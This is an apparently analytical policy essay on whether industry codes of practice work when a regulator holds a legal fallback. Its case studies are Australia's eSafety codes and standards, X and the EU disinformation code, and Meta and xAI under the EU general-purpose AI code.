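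Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King names impartial checks and outside pressure as features of schemes that work. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have outside auditors but no regulator behind it, so it would lack the regulatory power that eventually closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

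### Australia's online-safety codes

Three technology codes show how much depends on whom the rules bind.

| Code | Who drafts it | Whom it binds | What binds a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's online-safety codes | Industry associations | Every company in that part of the industry | The same code, or a standard written by eSafety |
| EU disinformation code | Platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and others | Companies that sign | Duties under the Digital Services Act, for large platforms |
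| EU code for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, after consultation | Companies that sign | The AI Act, which they must satisfy in another way |

Australia has followed the four steps most closely. Its Online Safety Act directed industry associations to draft codes for eight parts of the online industry, covering material such as child abuse images and terrorist propaganda. eSafety (2023) explained that it could register only drafts that provided "appropriate community safeguards".

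In June 2023 eSafety announced that it had accepted five drafts. According to Communications Alliance (2023), an industry body, eSafety gave the industry four weeks to revise a sixth, for search engines, to take account of generative AI. It registered the new version in September. It refused the other two drafts, one for messaging, dating and gaming services and one for websites, apps and file storage, including Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's OneDrive. Among other things, the refused drafts lacked a commitment to look for known abuse images in stored files, which neither Apple nor Microsoft was doing in 2022.

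eSafety then wrote its own standards for the two groups, which took effect in December 2024. They require many storage and messaging services to detect known abuse material where this is technically feasible. A standard is also riskier for a company than a code. eSafety can seek a fine as soon as a company breaks a standard, but if a company breaks a code, eSafety must first order it to comply. The maximum fine was almost A$700,000 a day in 2023, according to Medianet (2023), and Parliament later raised the maximum to A$49.5 million.

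The standards have affected companies that would probably never have signed a code. In 2025 eSafety warned a company that it was breaking one of the standards. Its websites turned ordinary photographs of people, including schoolchildren, into fake nudes. The company withdrew the service from Australia within months.

The industry may also have learned to draft codes that eSafety would accept. By September 2025 eSafety had registered a second set of codes, on material unsuitable for children, according to *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025). These included codes for the two groups whose drafts eSafety had refused in 2023. But the second set dealt with different material, so it may have been easier to agree on.

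The main weakness was the 18-month delay between the refusal and the new standards, during which a company that disliked them could carry on as before. An AI developer might release several new models in that time, so a regulator should have its fallback ready before the talks begin.

A company can also dispute which rules apply to it. In August 2026 the Federal Court decided that a second standard did not bind X because a platform can belong to only one category (Australasian Lawyer, *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard*, 2026). X still has to follow the rules for its own category. If Parliament wants services that combine posts and private messages to meet both sets of rules, it has to write that into the law.

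Imposing a standard also doesn't guarantee that every company will do enough. In October 2026 eSafety publicly told large gaming companies to do more to protect children and threatened penalties, according to The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that a new Act has since raised the penalties for ignoring removal notices and let eSafety block services made mainly to generate fake nude images.

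### X and the disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 without legal backing. Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter (now X) signed a stronger version in 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and withdrew it from the code in May 2023. The withdrawal broke no law, and the company no longer had to report on its progress alongside its competitors.

Three months later, the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. It requires them to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including those to elections, whether or not they have signed a code. In July 2025 the disinformation code gained a formal role under the Act. Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check whether the largest signatories keep their commitments. The Act's preamble also lets officials consider an unexplained refusal to join when deciding whether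 a platform has broken the law.

The European Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. It found that X had misled users with its blue ticks, kept an inadequate record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers seeking data. *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (BSS, 2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these faults in July 2026. X had six months to carry it out, according to *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (Executive Digest, 2026).

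If X meets that deadline, it will open its data to researchers more than three and a half years after leaving a code that already asked for this. So the law reached a company whose owner had refused to cooperate, but only after a long delay. It also did not restore every commitment X gave up, because the fine concerned transparency rather than how X handles false claims.

Signatories can weaken a voluntary code without leaving it. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos and would drop the code's commitments on fact-checking. It is more useful to count the commitments each company has accepted, because officials who count only signatures would miss such changes.

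### Meta, xAI and the code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce serious risks. Thirteen independent experts drafted a code that explains how to meet these requirements, and the Commission published it in July 2025. If the code had been late or inadequate, the Act would have let the Commission write common rules instead.

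Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice, even though the Commission had made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI, now called SpaceXAI, signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, which it considered harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists 21 companies that signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

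Musk's company X left the disinformation code before the law behind it applied, but his company xAI signed the safety chapter two days before the AI Act's duties began. We would expect this if a legal fallback changes an unwilling leader's decision. But Musk's opinions could also explain both choices, because he objects strongly to the moderation of political speech and has warned about AI for years.

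Meta refused to sign the code, but the law still applies to it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. This is the main difference from the White House and Seoul promises, which a company could ignore without breaking any law.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so for a year Meta and xAI risked little by staying out. It can now examine models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers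 to have signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters another way.

The office can penalise Meta for breaking the Act, but not for declining to sign the code. It could compare Meta's answers with those of a signatory, such as Google, on the same chapter to judge whether Meta gained by staying out. Meta's refusal did little harm if it has done equivalent work by another method, but if it has done less and the office takes no action, signatories will have a reason to leave.

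### Other inducements

A regulator can reward companies that join a code as well as threaten those that don't. The Commission has said that developers outside the AI code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they comply. It also rewards signatories in ways that cost the public little. It gave them some time to carry out all the measures, and under the AI Act it must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

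Less frequent inspection can be a strong reward. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which a company certified as "clean" could delay inspections and possible fines. But Responsible Care attracted companies with more pollution to hide, and a promise of fewer inspections could attract similar companies. A regulator should offer this reward only after a company has passed a full inspection, and should keep some unannounced visits.

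Governments can also make cooperation a condition of their contracts. For instance, a health ministry could buy AI systems only from developers that exchange warnings about jailbreaks. This would influence companies that want the contract, but have little effect on a social media platform that sells to advertisers. Government buyers may also want fewer limits than a safety regulator does, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. A safety condition therefore works best if the department buying the product can't waive it.

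Published comparisons can work without the threat of a fine, provided companies measure the same thing. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because US law already required every large plant to report its emissions. AI developers have no equivalent. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a public list of the decisions behind developers' safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Each developer could still decide for itself, but outsiders could see where its choices differed from its rivals'.

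### What can go wrong

When companies help write the rules, they may write rules they all already meet. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. Martino Lena argues that compliance still depends partly on developers' own criteria. Independent drafters reduce this danger but don't remove it, because they rely on the companies for technical knowledge. The best protection is a regulator willing to refuse a draft, as eSafety was.

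A regulator can also grow too close to an industry. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of favouring nuclear companies and leaving some high-priority safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years. If companies expect a regulator to accept almost any code of practice, the legal fallback gives them little reason to write a strong one.

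Common rules can burden small companies more than large ones. One of Australia's two refused codes covered the operators of every website Australians can visit. PIJI, an Australian journalism organisation, advised news producers to check whether the codes applied to them, and even that check takes time for a small publisher. The EU's third draft handled this better by applying 16 of its 18 commitments only to developers of the most advanced models.

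Codes about online content can also lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Most false claims are legal, so a platform that fears a fine may delete doubtful posts. Before the Commission fined X, US Vice President JD Vance said the expected penalty was for refusing to censor. The decision was easier to defend because it concerned deceptive design and access to information, not which opinions X allowed. A code on disinformation should likewise focus on matters such as who paid for an advertisement and how users can appeal.

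Critics of eSafety's draft standards feared that the standards would force companies to weaken the encryption that keeps outsiders from reading private messages. The final standards don't require this. Some abuse will therefore go undetected, but weaker encryption would have exposed every user to criminals and hostile governments.

Finally, companies may not believe the threat. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU has also postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). Companies may reasonably expect other deadlines to move too.

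In the game, the code costs a company 2, so a company that puts the chance of enforcement at 40% would reject it unless the standard cost more than 5. Few regulators could justify a standard that harsh. A better approach is to make enforcement more likely, by hiring inspectors before the deadline and writing the standard's start date into the law. The regulator can also use its powers early on a simple case, such as a company that has ignored a request for information, so that other companies see it enforce the rules before they decide whether to sign.
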